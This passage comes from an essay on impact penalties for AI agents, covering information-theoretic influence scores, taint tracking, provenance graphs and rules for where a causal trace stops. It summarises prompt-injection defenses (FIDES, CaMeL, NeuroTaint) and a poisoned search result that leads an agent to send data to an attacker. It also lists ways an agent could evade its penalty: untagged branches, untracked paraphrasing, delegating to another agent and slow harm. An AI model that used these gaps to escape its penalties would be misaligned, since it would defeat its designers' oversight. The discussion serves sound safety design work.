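For positions, the score also depends on noise. Suppose the robot's actions can spread an object's next position over a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and random disturbances add an error of 1 millimetre. The score is then ½ log₂(1 + 10²) = 3.3 bits. If the robot could spread the position over 1 metre instead, the score would be 10 bits, only three times as high for a movement a hundred times larger. If the error were 1 centimetre, the score for the smaller movement would fall to half a bit. In a simulator without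 noise, the true value can be infinite. Seitzer and colleagues' method produces a finite number there only because the network's predictions have some variance and the number of sampled actions is limited.

In case E, suppose the edited line turns a feature on or off, and the nightly job copies it to 1,000 machines. The agent's edit shares one bit with each machine, but also only one bit with all 1,000 together, because anyone who has seen one machine knows the state of the others. Ay and Polani note that information flows do not add up the way flows of water do. The penalty formula still adds them, because it scores each object separately, and gives 1,000 bits. A designer probably wants this total here, because 1,000 machines have changed. But the total would be different if the designer listed the machines as one object, just as it was for the two carts that the robot pushed apart.

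### Rewards for having influence

Researchers developed most of these scores to encourage agents to increase their influence rather than reduce it. The best-known measure is *empowerment*, the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its future states. It is high in states where the agent could bring about many different futures. A robot on a grid that can stay put or move in four directions has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of one-step empowerment on an open floor, and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits in a corner, where two of the moves are blocked. Seitzer and colleagues show that their score, which uses uniformly random actions instead of searching for the best action distribution, cannot exceed the agent's one-step empowerment over an object.

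Magrans de Abril and Kanai contrast two definitions of influence over several steps. The original relates a sequence of actions to the final state, and a newer one relates it to the whole sequence of states. If a robot can flip the toggle switch or leave it alone in each of two steps, it can bring about four sequences of states, which is 2 bits, but only two final states, which is 1 bit. An impact penalty based on the whole sequence would count the robot turning a light off and on again, but one based on the final state would not.

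Their own reward approximates one-step empowerment. It is high where random actions lead to widely different next states and the network can accurately predict the result of the action the agent actually takes. They use a uniform distribution for the random actions because optimizing the distribution takes a lot of computation. The uniform distribution also keeps the reward from collapsing to zero under a deterministic policy.

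Seitzer and colleagues add their score to the task reward with a positive weight. When the simulated arm was rewarded only for influence, it learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. When it also had a task reward, it reached a 60% success rate four times as fast as without the bonus. They also used the score to choose which past episodes the agent learned from most often. This worked at least as well as an existing method that ranks episodes by how much energy the robot passes to the object, a quantity much closer to causal production.

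These results show that a learning agent can respond to the score, which a penalty also requires, but not what would happen if the score were subtracted from the reward. An agent that earns a bonus for influence has to approach objects, so it collects the data its network needs. An agent penalized for influence would tend to avoid them, so its network might never learn what its actions do to a vase. Seitzer and colleagues never penalized influence in their experiments, but found that their networks still sometimes struggled to learn the connection between actions and objects.

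Later research has kept looking for ways to increase useful influence. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) estimates which state factors and which parts of an action affect the reward. It then trains the agent to maximize a form of empowerment that gives more weight to the actions that matter for the reward, and reports better results than existing methods across 39 simulated tasks. Other researchers have turned to actual causation, or what caused what in a particular case. *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work by Caleb Chuck and colleagues on discovering actual causes automatically in complex environments. A penalty has to identify actual causes to distinguish the robot that broke the vase from one that only stood beside it.

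The method of Cao and colleagues also produces a list that a penalty could use, of state factors that have little or no effect on the reward. The method swaps these factors' values between recorded steps to create extra training data. A vase in the robot's way would probably be on the list if breaking it didn't affect the task. An impact penalty is meant to protect these factors, even though an agent that only has to learn its task can safely ignore them.

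## Tracing an agent's output through software

A designer who scores an agent in bits needs probabilities for actions the agent didn't take. Software offers a more direct method. A program can attach a tag to everything the agent writes and copy the tag to whatever other programs compute from that data. Security engineers call this *taint tracking* and use it mainly to find where untrusted input ends up.

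A tag resembles the marks in Salmon's early theory, but the tracker actually marks everything the agent writes, so there is no need to ask what a process *would* transmit if it were marked. Unlike a scratch on a stone, a tag lasts only if the tracker copies it at every step, so it can be no more reliable than the copying rules.

### Rules for copying tags

Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, divide these rules into three kinds, which translate into a penalty as follows:

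1. *Introduction.* Whenever the agent writes a value, the tracker tags it. All other data starts without a tag.
2. *Propagation.* Whenever a program computes something, the tracker works out the tag of the result. A constant in the program's text has no tag, a copy has the same tag as the original, and a sum has a tag if either number has one.
3. *Checking.* At endpoints the designer has chosen, such as files outside the agent's boundary, the tracker reads the tags and adds to the amount m_i(t) in the penalty.

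In their worked example, a program receives the number 20 from a user, doubles it and stores 40 in x. It then adds 5 and stores 45 in y. The tracker tags the input, and also tags x and y because they are computed from it. When the program tries to jump to the instruction at address y, the tracker halts it, because an attacker who can choose that address can take over the program. A penalty would use the same check, but add to a score instead of halting the program.

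The simplest tag is a single yes or no, but Schwartz and colleagues note that a tracker can also record which source a value came from. For a penalty, the tag should contain the agent's name and the time step of the action. If a total combines a figure the agent wrote at step 12 with one from a colleague, its tag lists both sources. The designer needs the time step to know which action to penalize, because a tag may reach an endpoint long after the agent acted.

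### One line on 1,000 machines

In case E, a software agent edits one line of a configuration file, and a nightly job copies the line to 1,000 machines. Suppose the agent changes `compress=off` to `compress=on`, which makes a file-transfer program compress files before it sends them. The tag travels like this:

1. The agent's editing tool writes the new line, which takes up 12 bytes, and tags all of them.
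2. The nightly job reads the line and sends it to each machine together with its tag.
3. Each machine saves the line and the tag in its own settings.
4. When the program on a machine has a file to send, it reads the setting and decides whether to compress the file.

Suppose 400 of the machines send 50 files each the next day, and the other 600 send none. Of those 400 machines, 100 send only photographs, which the program never compresses.

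| What the designer counts | Score for case E |
|---|---|
| Edits | 1 |
| Tagged bytes, including the original line | 12,012 |
| Machines that receive the tagged line | 1,000 |
| Machines whose program reads the tagged setting | 400 |
| Machines that behave differently because of the edit | 300 |
| Files handled differently on the first day | 15,000 |
| Distinct decisions altered | 1 |

All seven scores describe the same events. If the designer counts edits, the agent can put fifty changes into one edit and be penalized once. Counting bytes penalizes length, so a 500-byte comment copied to every machine would score 500,500, even though programs ignore comments. The byte count also depends on the editing tool, because a tool that rewrites a whole file to change one line would tag all of it.

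Counting distinct decisions gives a score of 1 because every machine faces the same choice, whether to compress. This matches the single bit of information the edit shares with all the machines together, but the score would be the same for ten machines as for 1,000. Counting files, by contrast, gives a score that grows every day until the designer decides to stop counting.

Counting the machines that read the setting seems the best default. It leaves out copies that no program has used, doesn't depend on the length of the line, and requires only a record of the actual run. If the other 600 machines send files later, the tracker can add them.

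The tracker can't find the figure of 300 from tags alone. It must also determine what each program would have done with the old setting, which is a question about dependence. Here this is easy, because the file's history contains the old line and the program's rule about photographs is known. It would be harder if the setting affected how machines respond to one another.

### Branches that lose tags

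The tracker described so far copies a tag when data moves from one place to another, which is called *explicit flow*. In an *implicit flow*, data determines which instruction runs next. In this program, the agent's setting is either 0 or 1:

```
a = agent_setting()
b = 0
if a == 1:
    b = 1
save(b)
```

The program always saves a number equal to the agent's setting, but b never gets a tag because both of its possible values are constants in the program's text. Eight such branches would copy a whole byte without its tag, and a short loop could copy a message of any length the same way.

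Tagging whatever the program writes inside a branch that depends on a tagged value fixes the problem only if the setting is 1. If it is 0, the program skips the fourth line, so the tracker has nothing to tag. The program saves an untagged 0, although it would have saved 1 if the agent had chosen the other setting.

Schwartz and colleagues use a similar program to explain why no tracker that observes only a single run can solve this. Detecting that b depends on the branch requires information about what happens on the path the program didn't take. They suggest combining tracking with static analysis, in which another program examines the code, including both paths of each branch. Alternatively, the designer can adopt rules of thumb that suit the application.

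Static analysis relies slightly on counterfactual dependence, because it considers alternative paths through a program's code, but it doesn't simulate what the rest of the world would have done. The designer can also analyze each program once and reuse the result.

The same problem affects the compressed files in case E. Their contents come from the original files, and the tagged setting only determines which routine processes them. A tracker limited to explicit flow would therefore leave all 15,000 files untagged, though it could still record that the programs read the setting.

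### When everything has a tag

Schwartz and colleagues call a missed flow *undertainting* and call a tag on data that doesn't derive from the source *overtainting*. Rules that reduce one often increase the other. Suppose a program uses a number from the agent to look up an entry in a table. The entry has no tag, but the agent chose it, so the designer might decide to tag any entry the program looks up using a tagged number.

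They show how this rule can fail in tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic. Tcpdump uses the first byte of each packet to look up the routine that prints that kind of packet. If the looked-up routine inherits the packet's tag, the check for unsafe jumps raises a false alarm on every non-trivial run.

Tags also spread to more and more of a program's data as it runs, because the basic rules only add them. Schwartz and colleagues call this *taint spread*. Some of these tags are wrong. For example, programs often set a value to zero by combining it with itself using exclusive or. The result is zero whatever the value was, but a simple tracker still copies the tag because it checks only the inputs. Some trackers recognize this pattern and remove the tag.

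Other tags are correct but useless. Suppose the agent places an order in a shop's database, which numbers each order by adding one to the last number. Every later order number derives from a counter that the agent changed, so every later order gets a tag. These tags don't count as overtainting under the definition above. The designer can only fix the problem by deciding that order numbers don't matter and giving them a weight of zero.

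Tracing whole programs instead of individual values makes the problem worse. An operating system can log which files each process reads and writes, with far less overhead than following every computation. An investigator can use these logs to build a *provenance graph*, a diagram of where each piece of data came from. But the logs don't record what happened inside a process. If a nightly job converts 200 reports one after another, the log records only that 200 files were read and 200 written. The investigator has to assume that each output could have come from any input read before it, which gives up to 20,100 links when only 200 are real.

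Researchers who reconstruct computer break-ins from such logs call this *dependence explosion*. Long-running processes are the worst affected. Once a mail server has handled one message from the agent, the graph connects the agent to every message the server sends until it restarts. A penalty computed from that graph would depend mostly on how busy the server was.

The designer can reduce the damage by dividing a long-running process into units of work, such as one report or one e-mail, and linking each output only to the inputs of the same unit. This is accurate if the units are independent. It would miss a case where the agent's first report changes a setting that the job then applies to the other 199.

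### Measuring how much gets through

A yes-or-no tag doesn't distinguish an agent that controls a value completely from one that can barely change it. Schwartz and colleagues mention work by Newsome and others that quantifies how much control a user has over a function's output. For a function that always gives the same output for the same input, a natural measure is log₂ N, where N is the number of different outputs the user can bring about. This is the channel capacity from input to output. For an input x of 32 bits, it gives these results:

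| How the program computes y | Possible values of y | Influence of x on y |
|---|---|---|
| y = x | 4,294,967,296 | 32 bits |
| y = the last four bits of x | 16 | 4 bits |
| y = 1 if x is 7, and 0 otherwise | 2 | 1 bit |
| y = x exclusive or x | 1 | 0 bits |

A simple tracker with a rule for branches would tag y in all four programs. In the third row, the mutual information between y and a random input would be less than a hundred-millionth of a bit, because a random 32-bit number is almost never 7, even though an agent that wants y to be 1 can send a 7.

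*Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity* (McCamant and Ernst, 2008) models a program as a network of pipes that carry information. Each value is a pipe whose capacity is its length in bits, and a branch with two outcomes can carry at most one bit. The maximum flow from a secret input to a public output is an upper bound on how much of the secret the output can reveal. A penalty could use the same method, with the agent's output as the source and the object that receives it as the sink.

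Suppose the agent sends a report of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, to a program that turns on a warning light if the report contains the word "urgent". The maximum flow from the report to the light is 1 bit, no matter how the program searches the text, because the report can affect the light only through a single yes-or-no answer.

In case E, the edited line has 12 bytes, or 96 bits, but each machine's program reduces it to on or off. The maximum flow to any one machine is therefore 1 bit, and the total is 1,000 bits if the designer scores the machines separately. If the designer scores them together, the maximum flow is 96 bits, because the original line carries 96 bits and the machines could in principle extract different bits from it. They all extract the same bit, so the true flow is 1 bit. The maximum flow would also be 1 bit if the nightly job reduced the line to on or off before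 copying it. The method gives an upper limit, and how close it is to the true flow can depend on the order of a program's steps.

This is a compromise between production and dependence. The network of pipes comes from what the program did in the actual run, but the capacities describe how much could have passed through each pipe. The designer doesn't need to know how likely the agent was to choose one setting or the other, so the agent can't reduce its score to zero by being perfectly predictable.

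### Text that passes through a language model

Language models make tags much harder to copy correctly. A model computes each word of its response from all the text it has received (its context). A strict tracker would therefore give every word of the response all the tags in the context, causing dependence explosion in a single step. A looser tracker could tag only the passages that the model copies word for word, but then a paraphrase would remove the tag.

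*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) suggests how often the strict rule is wrong. The researchers examined applications that insert outside text into a prompt and then use the model's response in a sensitive operation. For 353 pairs of inserted text and operation, they asked whether someone who controlled the text could get content of their choosing through the model to the operation. This was possible for 110 pairs and not for the other 243, so a tracker that tags every response would be wrong for 69% of the 353 pairs. When GPT-5.5 made these judgements, 69.4% of the flows it reported were real, but it found only 39.1% of the real ones.

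Most work on this problem aims to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that an agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels an agent's data to show whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. A model's response gets the combined labels of everything in the conversation, because nobody can tell precisely which parts the model used. Before the agent takes a consequential action, such as sending an e-mail, FIDES checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted data could have influenced it.

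Under this rule, a single untrusted e-mail taints the rest of the conversation. FIDES avoids some of this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. If a user asks the agent to summarize three e-mails and send the summary to a colleague, the agent has a second model, which has no tools, write the summary. The summary goes into another variable, and the agent sends it without reading it. If the agent needs to know something about the e-mails, such as whether they request a meeting, the second model can return just a yes or a no. The label records that the answer can carry only one bit, and the designer may decide that one bit of untrusted influence is acceptable.

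Costa and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o, now an old model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack tasks. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks, none succeeded against either that agent or FIDES. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed without attacks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
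|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent's results with checks show how much cautious tagging can reduce task completion, especially in Slack, where the agent completed only a fifth of the tasks. Storing text in variables recovered part of the loss, except in travel, where the checks rarely blocked anything and the model had trouble using the variables. A stronger model, o1, used them better.

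The guarantee covers only explicit flows. An attacker who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still learn something about the data it read. Costa and colleagues considered a guarantee that also covered implicit flows, but found it too restrictive because it would essentially stop an agent from writing anything public once it had read anything secret.

Other work gives the tracker more to follow by writing the agent's plan as ordinary code. In the CaMeL framework, one model turns the user's request into a short Python program, and a separate model handles untrusted text without being able to change the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to multi-agent systems. These designs would also help a penalty, because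 a tracker can follow a program's variables and branches in a way it can't follow a model's reasoning.

### Reconstructing influence from the log

A designer can look for signs of influence after an agent has finished working, instead of copying tags while it works. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which reads an agent's log and builds a provenance graph of its tool calls. It then tries to identify which outside sources influenced which sensitive actions.

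NeuroTaint's graph continues from one session to the next. In one example, an agent stores a confidential forecast, say, that a project will bring in $84.6 million, and uses it in a report three days later. A tracker that starts over each session wouldn't connect the report to the forecast. NeuroTaint saves the label with the stored note and restores it when the agent retrieves the note. The settings files in case E also need labels saved with them, because the job that copies them may run hours after the agent has stopped.

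When the agent takes a sensitive action, NeuroTaint checks whether content from each source appears in it. It looks for:

- a unique code that it added to the source beforehand;
- stretches of text that the source and the action have in common;
- similar meaning, which it measures by turning both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them;
- similar meaning between the action and short pieces of the source, in case the relevant sentence is buried in a long document.

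None of these checks works if the source affected the agent's choice without contributing any content. In another example, a poisoned search result makes an agent send its research to an attacker's website. The attacker's instructions don't have to appear in what the agent sends. For such cases, NeuroTaint replaces the search result with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit influence.

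This is again the but-for test, with a model's judgment in place of a simulation. The model also outputs its confidence in that judgment, which Cai and colleagues note isn't a calibrated probability. Because NeuroTaint removes one source at a time, it would identify neither of two e-mails as a cause if each was enough on its own to make an agent forward a file. The but-for test likewise fails to count Suzy's throw as a cause when Billy has also thrown a rock.

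Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, in half of which a source influences a sensitive action. NeuroTaint flagged 93.5% of the scenarios with such an influence, and 92.1% of all the scenarios it flagged were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison favors NeuroTaint, since its developers designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow it looks for. FIDES was also built for a different task, blocking dangerous actions as they happen, which only requires detecting that untrusted text *could* have influenced an action. NeuroTaint analyzes actions after they happen, so it can't block them, but its results can still be used to compute a penalty.

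### Marks inside the text

The unique code that NeuroTaint adds to a source is closer to Salmon's idea of a mark than an ordinary tag is. It is part of the text, so it persists when someone copies the text through software that has no tracker. If the code turns up in an e-mail, that part of the e-mail almost certainly came from the source. But a model that paraphrases a document may leave the code out. Cai and colleagues expect a code at the end of a document to survive most summaries that cut off the end of long texts, though the code would probably be the first thing cut.

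A statistical watermark is harder to remove because it is spread over the whole text. In one simple design, the agent's software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary in half before each new word. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a word from one half, called the favored half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favored words. In 400 words of ordinary text, about 200 should be favored, with a standard deviation of 10. If 240 or more are, the text almost certainly has the watermark, since this happens by chance only about once in 30,000 such texts.

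The evidence weakens as people edit the text. If someone replaces half of those 400 words, the text will still contain about 220 favored words, and ordinary text contains at least that many about one time in 40. A watermark is also useless for case E, because the agent can't choose freely among words when it writes `compress=on`.

Watermarks might be most useful when somebody trains a new model on the agent's writing, a case where tags fail completely. No tracker can follow a sentence through training, because millions of documents each slightly change the same billions of numbers. But if enough of the training text has the watermark, the new model may learn the slight preference for favored words. A test of its output could then show that it learned from the agent. The result would apply to the new model as a whole, so a designer couldn't use it to decide which of the model's later actions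 to penalize the agent for.

### When the agent is the source

Most of these defenses trace untrusted input into an agent, whereas a penalty traces the agent's output outward. Engineers have begun to study parts of that outward path. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) cites several studies in which the untrusted source is text written by a language model, which triggered security flaws in ordinary software, for instance by inserting commands into a database query.

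Reversing the direction of the trace makes it easy to start. A defender has to work out whether a malicious e-mail influenced the agent's reply, which requires some account of what happens inside the model. A penalty doesn't depend on why the agent wrote the reply, so the trace can start by tagging everything the agent writes.

The labels in FIDES need little change to trace an agent's output. Costa and colleagues describe a version in which the label on each piece of data lists everyone who may have contributed to it. When a program combines two pieces of data, it merges their lists. The designer can add the agent's name to the list for everything the agent writes, and FIDES's rule for tools then adds the name to the list for any data that a tool may have written as a result.

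The agent can also move data it didn't write. Suppose it forwards a 20-page contract to a customer by passing a variable, without reading the text. The firm's lawyers wrote the contract, but the agent chose the recipient. A penalty on the text the agent generates would count only the short command, while a penalty on all the text it sends would count 20 pages. FIDES labels the choice of action separately from the data the action uses, so the designer can count the delivery as one act by the agent and attribute the text to the lawyers.

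Tracing becomes difficult when another model reads what the agent wrote. Suppose a second agent receives 40 messages in a morning, one of them from the first agent. If every response inherits all the labels in the conversation, everything the second agent writes for the rest of the day will carry the first agent's label. This rule makes agents less useful in a security system, as it did in the Slack tasks. If a penalty used the same rule, the first agent would learn never to write to the second, even when a message would help them both.

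Costa and colleagues mention a more precise method, by Siddiqui and others. It estimates which messages influenced a response, then has the model write the response again using only those messages. If the second agent can answer a customer without the first agent's message, the new answer's label doesn't need to include the first agent's name. The label is correct even if the estimate was wrong, because the model never saw the other messages when it wrote the final version.

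In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a file left by an agent passes its tags to a model's output only if the file's contents reach the model. The rule then treats everything the model writes afterwards as influenced by those contents. An ordinary program that reads the file without showing it to a model, such as a nightly backup, doesn't spread the tags to anything a model writes.

The paper also requires that only an outside procedure, never the model that wrote the text, can remove a tag. A penalty needs this rule even more than a security system does, because the paper addresses malicious text spreading between agents, whereas a penalty gives the agent itself a reason to remove its tags. If an agent could declare its own output harmless, training would reward it for doing so. Training would also reward the agent for finding any gap in the copying rules, such as passing its messages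 through a branch like the one in the five-line program or asking an untracked service to paraphrase them.

A security engineer can often tolerate some undertainting, since an attacker still has to find the gap and use it. Undertainting is riskier when training an agent, because the agent tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever lowers its penalty, so it may soon exploit even an obscure gap. The designer therefore has reason to prefer rules that tag too much where the agent can choose the route its output takes, and more precise rules where it can't. For example, if the agent has no control over how the nightly job runs, the designer can divide the job into separate units of work.

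Tags follow the agent's output only through channels equipped to carry them. If a manager reads the agent's memo on a screen and then phones a supplier, the trace ends at the screen.

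## Deciding how far along the chain to count

A complete trace has no natural end, so the designer has to choose where to stop. With better equipment, the trace of the agent's memo could continue past the screen and the manager's phone call. It could include the supplier shipping a part, a driver delivering it and stopping for lunch, and the café ordering more bread.

### Why the trace doesn't end by itself

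According to Hall's thesis of transitivity, a cause of a cause is also a cause, however many steps lie between. In *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, McDonnell quotes Hall's remark that an analysis with this feature will probably count the big bang among the causes of today's snowfall. Hall accepts this result because he thinks people who object to it have in mind a narrower sense of "cause" that picks out the causes worth mentioning. By the same reasoning, a robot that moves a box today is a cause of much that happens in the building next year.

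A penalty based on the amount transferred still grows with the length of the chain. Suppose the robot sets the first of ten identical 2 kg carts moving at 1 m/s, and each cart hits the next without losing energy. Each collision passes on the full 2 kg·m/s of momentum. The robot supplied 2 kg·m/s, but the penalty formula adds up the momentum every cart receives, so the total is 20 kg·m/s.

Some philosophers reject transitivity. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, discusses a case from Michael McDermott. A dog bites a right-handed terrorist on the right hand, so he pushes the detonator with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and that push caused the explosion, but intuitively, the bite did not cause the explosion.

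David Lewis had used transitivity to explain causation in cases with a backup. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot, but it depends on the bullet in flight, which depends on the shot, so by transitivity the shot caused the death. Hitchcock reaches the same conclusion without transitivity. He holds fixed that the supervisor didn't shoot. Without the trainee's shot, the victim would then have lived, so an *active route* runs from the shot to the death. He finds no comparable route from the bite to the explosion.

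A case like the dog bite can arise in a storeroom. A robot blocks the left aisle, so a worker walks down the right one and starts the press, as he would have done anyway. A log that includes transfers of information connects the robot to the press, because light from the blocked aisle changed the worker's path. Hitchcock's test would remove the connection, but the program would have to compute what the worker would have done if the aisle had been clear.

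### Five places to stop

Suppose the robot pushes a cart, which knocks a vase off a shelf three seconds later. An hour later a worker slips on the fragments. The next day the manager bans vases from the building.

| Stopping rule | What it counts | How an agent could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of one minute | Cart, vase | Cause harm slowly |
| Discount of one half per link | All four events, with weights 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ | Put more links in between |
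| Threshold of 0.1 kg·m/s | Cart, vase | Use many small pushes |
| Stop at another agent's free choice | Cart, vase, worker's fall | Get somebody else to do it |
| Permitted routes (here, moving the cart) | Vase, worker's fall, ban | Send the effect along a permitted route |

A fixed horizon needs the least memory, since the program can delete old entries from the log. It also keeps remote physical effects from dominating the total. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an argument about an AI system whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth. Within a billion years the planets' orbits shift considerably, and killing every human would be a trivial impact compared with the mass this displaces. They conclude that a measure has to reflect what people value, but a horizon of a century would also remove the orbits from the total. A horizon that is too short misses delayed effects,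 such as the worker's fall under the one-minute rule. Naiff and Goel give a similar warning about penalties that simulate a limited window after each action.

Discounting each link keeps the total finite if the discount factor is smaller than one divided by the number of branches at each step. The row of carts doesn't branch, so with a factor of one half its total never exceeds 4 kg·m/s, however long the row is. But if everyone who gets a message forwards it to three others, each stage has three times as many recipients at half the weight, so its weighted total is 1.5 times that of the stage before. The agent could also reduce the penalty for breaking the vase by a factor of about 1,000 by standing ten dominoes between itself and the vase. Discounting by elapsed time instead prevents this, but again makes the penalty for slow harms small.

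A threshold removes reflected light and other trivial transfers from the log. The designer can apply it to the running total for each object to stop the agent from evading it by splitting one push into many. In the example, the threshold also excludes the worker's fall, but for a poor reason. The fragments had been lying still for an hour, so they had none of the robot's momentum left to pass on.

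Stopping at a free choice resembles the legal rule that a third party's deliberate act can end the responsibility of whoever acted earlier. It also limits clinginess, because the agent has no reason to control what people do with its work. But it rewards delegation. Naiff and Goel describe a similar gap in penalties on an agent for increasing its own abilities, which it can avoid by building a second agent that gains the abilities instead. This works only if the second agent is outside the first's control when it starts to act, so Chen's remedy of treating everything under common control as one agent wouldn't close the gap.

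The rule also has to define which choices are free. A worker who slips hasn't chosen anything, but one who throws out a crate because the robot falsely told him it was contaminated has made a choice. A list of permitted routes lets the designer treat these cases differently. For example, the designer might exempt effects that reach people through accurate reports and fully count those that reach them through false ones. Somebody has to write the list, and the program has to recognise each route.

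### Signals that fade

A penalty measured in bits sometimes needs no extra rule, because noise weakens the signal along the way. Suppose the robot sends a yes or a no, each half the time, through a chain of relays. Each relay passes on what it receives but flips it with probability 0.1. After n relays, the last message matches the first with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which gives these results:

| Relays | Chance of a match | Information left | Effect of a yes on the chance that the last message is yes |
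|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits | +80 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.32 bits | +64 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.20 bits | +51 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.008 bits | +11 |

If each link receives only what the previous link sends, no link can have more information about the start than the one before it. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. In this chain, each later relay preserves roughly 64% of the information that reached it, so even the scores of infinitely many relays add up to only about 1.4 bits.

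Many chains in software don't fade, because computers correct copying errors. In case E, the thousandth machine gets exactly the same configuration line as the first. Branching can also more than offset the loss from noise. If each relay sends its message to two others, the number of recipients doubles at each stage while the information each one receives falls by about 36%, so the total across recipients grows by 28% per stage.

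The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. Suppose the press from case B is at the end of the chain and comes down when the last message is yes. Each time it comes down, it delivers its full 500 joules, however long the chain is. After ten relays, the robot's yes still raises the chance that the press comes down by 11 percentage points, from about 45% to about 55%, although the score in bits is less than a hundredth of what it would be without noise.

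The gap arises because, for small effects, the number of bits is about 0.72 times the square of the change in probability. Halving the change in probability therefore cuts the score to a quarter. A cut-off at 0.01 bits would exclude the press altogether. A threshold that tracks harm should apply to the change in probability multiplied by the size of the possible harm, and somebody has to estimate both.

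### Disturbances that grow

In a chaotic system, a displacement of one nanometre that doubles every second exceeds a metre after 30 seconds. Naiff and Goel give the example of someone who lifts a finger, which changes the weather and delays a couple's conception of a child by a few seconds. A different person is born, which changes the future of the world. Since almost any act has consequences like these, they argue that an impact measure should count only effects that somebody could predict.

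A trace of contacts cannot make that distinction. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so a twitch of the robot's arm reaches every surface in the storeroom within a tenth of a second, and a yes-or-no tag would soon mark the whole building. A log of energy works better because the robot's contribution spreads out and becomes negligible at any one place. If a storm does follow, its energy comes from sunlight and warm water, so the arm is a trigger, like the finger on the button in case B.

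The score in bits depends on what the designer treats as known. Given the position of every air molecule, whether the robot moved its arm might determine whether a storm forms next month, so the score could be a whole bit. Given only what weather stations record, knowing whether the arm moved doesn't improve the forecast, so the score is practically zero. The second calculation fits Naiff and Goel's advice, and I think it is right for most agents.

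Counting only the effects that the penalty's model can predict becomes risky if the agent predicts better than that model. Such an agent could cause a large effect with a small, well-chosen act, and the effect would be left out of the penalty as noise. Using the agent's own predictions would avoid the mismatch, but the agent could then lower its penalty by predicting badly. Naiff and Goel discuss a measure based on the agent's own estimates, and they have to assume that the agent doesn't tamper with its model of the world.

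### Chalk on a cue ball

Even a short, undisturbed causal chain can connect two events when the first didn't cause the second. For example, someone puts a chalk mark on the white ball, which then rolls across the table and knocks the black ball into a pocket. The chalking and the collision are causal interactions, and the rolling ball is a causal process, so an unbroken chain runs from the chalk to the pocket even though the chalk didn't sink the black ball.

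The example comes from James Woodward, who objects, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that we can know a process transmits some conserved quantity without knowing which of its features are relevant to the outcome. Salmon and Dowe both conceded in one way or another that their definitions give at best a necessary condition for one event to cause another.

Software agents often make changes that, like the chalk mark on the ball, are carried along without affecting the outcome. Suppose an agent corrects a comma in a contract, and the contract later obliges the firm to pay $1 million. The corrected comma is still in the contract when it reaches the accounts department, so a tracker that tags whole documents would connect the agent to the payment.

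Dowe replied with the idea of a *causal thread*, which connects one fact about an object's conserved quantity to another such fact through a chain of processes and interactions. The chain can switch from one object to another, or from one quantity to another, only at an interaction that changes those quantities. The encyclopedia's example is a rolling steel ball that picks up an electric charge without changing course and then hits another ball. No interaction links the ball's charge to its momentum, so no thread connects the charging to the collision.

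The same reasoning excludes the chalk, which adds a little mass to the white ball, as long as the collision transfers momentum but no mass. If some chalk rubs off on the black ball, the collision transfers both quantities. Dowe's second condition, for interactions that exchange several quantities, requires that a single law of nature govern the changes. He needed it for cases from Miguel and Paruelo, such as two billiard balls that collide just as one of them emits an alpha particle. They also describe a coincidence in which both interactions exchange the *same* quantity, and the condition doesn't help with that case.

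In a simulator, the designer can follow Dowe by keeping a separate log for each quantity, so that a transfer of charge never counts toward a later transfer of momentum. Separate logs don't help with the contract, because the comma and the price are both text and would go in the same log.

### Changing a feature slightly

A more practical test is to rerun the simulation with the traced feature slightly altered and see whether the details of the outcome change. Moving the chalk mark a millimetre to the left doesn't affect how the black ball drops, but making the white ball roll 1% faster gets the black ball to the pocket sooner. In the contract, moving the comma doesn't affect the payment, but changing the price does. The designer can then stop the trace at any link where the feature the agent affected makes no difference.

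The idea behind this test comes from Lewis's paper *Causation as Influence* (2000). In the definition that Hitchcock quotes, one event influences another if a substantial range of slightly different versions of the first would have led to different versions of the second. Lewis then counts any chain of influence as causation. The definition handles the case of Suzy and Billy's rocks, which was a counterexample to the simpler theory of dependence. If Suzy had thrown a moment earlier, the bottle would have shattered a moment earlier, but small changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference because his rock arrives too late.

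Hitchcock points out that the verdict depends on which alterations count as "not too distant", and that this can vary with context. The designer must similarly decide how large a change in the outcome counts, because in a simulation with enough decimal places, nearly everything influences everything else. For example, removing a milligram of chalk from a 170-gram ball changes the speed of an equally heavy black ball it hits by about three parts in a million.

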